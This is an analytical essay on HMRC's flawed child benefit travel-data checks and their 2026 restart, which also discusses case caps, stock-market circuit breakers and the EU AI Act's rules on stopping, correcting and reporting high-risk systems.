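In the rollout, HMRC suspended payments to 14,156 people (59%) whom it later found eligible or removed because of the payroll check. The National Audit Office's figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, given in its press statement, leaves out the payroll group. The 59% may slightly overstate the mistakes, because claimants could pass a phone call more easily than a request for documents, and the simpler payroll check also favoured them. By July 2026, Marks put the totals at about 14,400 eligible and 9,300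 ineligible.

The missing check accounts for 5,327 of the 14,156 people affected, or 38%, a smaller share of the damage than the publicity suggested. Many of the other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments even with the check, as 1,411 people did in the pilot, because HMRC still suspended payments before asking questions.

HMRC could not say how long the average family went without money. It completed 93% of the eligible families' enquiries by the end of December and backdated their payments. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC points to the low number of complaints and payouts, but it compensated only people who could show loss or distress, so the payouts are little guide to what the other 14,000 experienced.

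#### The savings

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had used the pilot to project savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 the government usually expects.

The £60 million comes to about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims that HMRC assumed, or four and a half years of payments for one child at the 2026 rate. It must therefore include payments that HMRC thinks would otherwise have continued, or past overpayments, and is not money recovered. It also leaves out the cost of putting the rollout right, which HMRC had not yet calculated. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be lower than the roughly £350 million that the government published as its estimate in 2024.

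The checks did find thousands of ineligible claims that HMRC's older methods tended to miss, and the National Audit Office advised HMRC to keep trying new approaches.

#### The 2026 restart

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week. Families now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. HMRC again checks payroll records first, its forms are shorter, and the Home Office also searches ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland families who travelled to Ireland. At first, a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted families to find out whether they understood the letters.

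HMRC raised the cap to 100 a week in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, according to Marks. A cap of 100 would have allowed only about 1,800, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100 by summer. HMRC has since ended the period of extra checks and treats the exercise as routine, although it had closed only about 650 of the 4,100 cases by late July. Almost half of the people in those closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compares favourably with 39% in the first rollout. But early closures were a poor guide last time, and most results were still missing. A mistake should do less harm now, since payments continue while families answer the first letter.

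HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel to limit the fall in savings, with safeguards against opening cases about absences before the child benefit award. This would again change a process that HMRC has only just tested, so it would need its own trial.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is also beginning a larger exercise. *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, a DWP press release, announces that the department has issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that may break benefit rules. It describes a flag as a reason for further enquiries, not as a sign of fraud. HMRC also knew that its travel data were only a starting point, but it suspended payments before making enquiries.

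### What a cap saves and what it costs

A cap of 50 cases a week exposes 500 people over ten weeks. At the first rollout's rate, about 295 of them would be eligible, compared with about 14,000 in that rollout. The cap limits how many people are exposed to errors but doesn't change the error rate.

A cap of 50 cases a week also makes everything slower. At that rate, HMRC would have needed more than nine years to open the first rollout's 23,794 enquiries. Auditing the 3,000 cases needed to find a one-in-a-thousand fault would take 60 weeks, though the fault would affect only about three people in that time.

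The cap matters most when outcomes are slow to arrive. Suppose an agency audits every case and needs n finished cases to recognise a fault. It opens V cases a week, and each takes W weeks to resolve. By the time it has the evidence, it has opened:

**n + VW cases**

With a six-week wait, 50 finished cases for a fault that affects 59% of people and 3,000 for one that affects one in a thousand, the formula gives these results:

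| Fault | New cases a week | Weeks to recognise it | Cases opened by then | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% of cases | 50 | 7 | 350 | about 210 |
| 59% of cases | 5,000 | 6 | 30,050 | about 17,700 |
| One in 1,000 | 50 | 66 | 3,300 | about 3 |
| One in 1,000 | 5,000 | 7 | 33,000 | 33 |

The cap protects about 17,500 people from the common fault with a delay of a week, but protecting 30 people from the rare fault takes a delay of more than a year. A low cap is therefore useful at the start of a rollout but a poor choice for the later stages.

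A statistical rule of thumb can help an agency decide how fast to raise its cap on cases. If the agency has checked n cases and found no sign of a particular fault, it can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 3/n of cases. If the next step contains k times as many cases, the fault should affect at most about 3k people in that step, or about six if the number of cases doubles and 30 if it grows tenfold. HMRC could not rely on this rule when its volume rose elevenfold from its first seven weeks to its next seven, because it had finished few of the first cases. The rule also assumes that the new people resemble those already checked, which fails if the agency starts in one region and expands to another.

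### Stop controls on stock markets

Stock markets have the most developed stop controls. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% triggers another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two limits do not apply late in the afternoon. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. These *circuit breakers* give people time to check whether a price reflects news or a mistake.

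The index hit the 7% limit four times in March 2020 but did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. The pauses may have calmed investors, but nobody knows what would have happened without them. Badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a pause at 5% and a full stop at 7%. It suspended the scheme within a week, after critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before the market closed.

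Circuit breakers act on the whole market after prices have moved. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, acts earlier. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Knight Capital, whose $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order, was the first firm that the SEC charged under it. Most of the rule's requirements have a counterpart in decisions about people:

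| What a broker must do | What a benefits agency could do |
|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit | Block suspensions beyond a daily number or total sum |
| Reject orders with an implausible price or size | Hold unusually large debts for a person to check |
| Reject apparent duplicates | Hold a second demand that covers the same period |
| Keep direct control of the checks | Make sure it can stop the software without the supplier's help |
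| Review the checks, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Have a named official test the limits and sign the result |

Agencies can use staged rollouts, caps and stop controls without knowing whether a particular decision is right, which is useful when they learn outcomes late. An exchange can reopen 15 minutes after a circuit breaker halts trading because the pause itself gives traders time to think, but a faulty eligibility rule will be just as faulty after a pause. An agency should therefore restart only when someone has examined the cause, rather than after a fixed time. Waiting is also more harmful for a claimant who needs the money than for most investors.

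### Stopping, correcting and reporting under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on stopping high-risk AI systems, correcting them and reporting incidents. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article does not define a safe state for each use. A factory robot may be safe once it stops moving, but stopping benefits software can leave people unpaid, so the provider and the agency need to agree beforehand which payments continue.

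Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. The article does not require the provider to find and compensate people who have already received wrong decisions. Articles 14 and 20 follow the same postponed timetable as the Act's logging rules.

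Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Switching the system off need not destroy evidence of those causes, as a hurried repair might.

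The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they don't shorten a long delay in detection. A 15-day deadline starting in mid-October would have given HMRC until the end of the month, when it stopped anyway. Ordinary errors may also fall outside the definition. A wrong refusal that discriminates against an ethnic group could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but it is less clear whether one caused by an arithmetical mistake would. Simple data matching such as HMRC's might not count as AI under the Act, even in a country where the Act applies.

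### When stopping does harm

Stopping a faulty system can hurt more people than the fault does. Suppose the benefits agency that makes 5,000 decisions a day switches off its software and has its ten reviewers decide every case by hand. Together they can handle 280 cases a day, so after ten days 47,200 people would be waiting for a decision, while the fault would have harmed 1,000 people in the same period.

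A narrower stop avoids most of this. If the agency lets approvals go through and holds only the 500 adverse decisions a day, 2,200 people are waiting after ten days, and those already on benefits keep receiving them. The narrower stop works only if the fault does not also cause many wrong approvals, which the agency can check by reviewing a small sample of approvals.

Stopping fraud checks costs money too. When HMRC halted the checks in October 2025, it had not started on about 14,700 matches. If 38% of the people matched were ineligible, as in the rollout, HMRC kept paying about 5,600 people who had no right to the money. At £27.05 a week for one child, those payments came to about £150,000 a week, or some £2.6 million by the restart in March. HMRC may recover part of it later. At the rollout's rates, the halt also spared about 8,700 eligible people a sudden suspension.

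A stop control that halts only new decisions does not help the people already affected. HMRC stopped new enquiries but left many existing suspensions in force while it worked through them, and it still had 20,800 open cases at the end of October. It could have resumed every payment until it had decided the case. If that had taken eight weeks, HMRC would have paid about £1.9 million to about 8,700 ineligible claimants, assuming one child each, and nearly 12,000 eligible families would have had their money back at once. HMRC would have had to weigh that cost against the hardship of leaving payments suspended.

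The fallback may also fail. Staff who have not decided a case by hand for years forget how, new staff never learned, and the old forms may refer to rules that have since changed. HMRC had to train its temporary staff in the payroll check during the crisis, and they used a simpler version of it. An agency can find such weaknesses beforehand by switching off the software for one office for a day and having staff decide that day's cases by hand. The exercise shows how many cases they can handle, and so how long the agency can leave the system off. It will cause some delay and probably some mistakes, so the agency should choose a quiet day and keep existing payments running.
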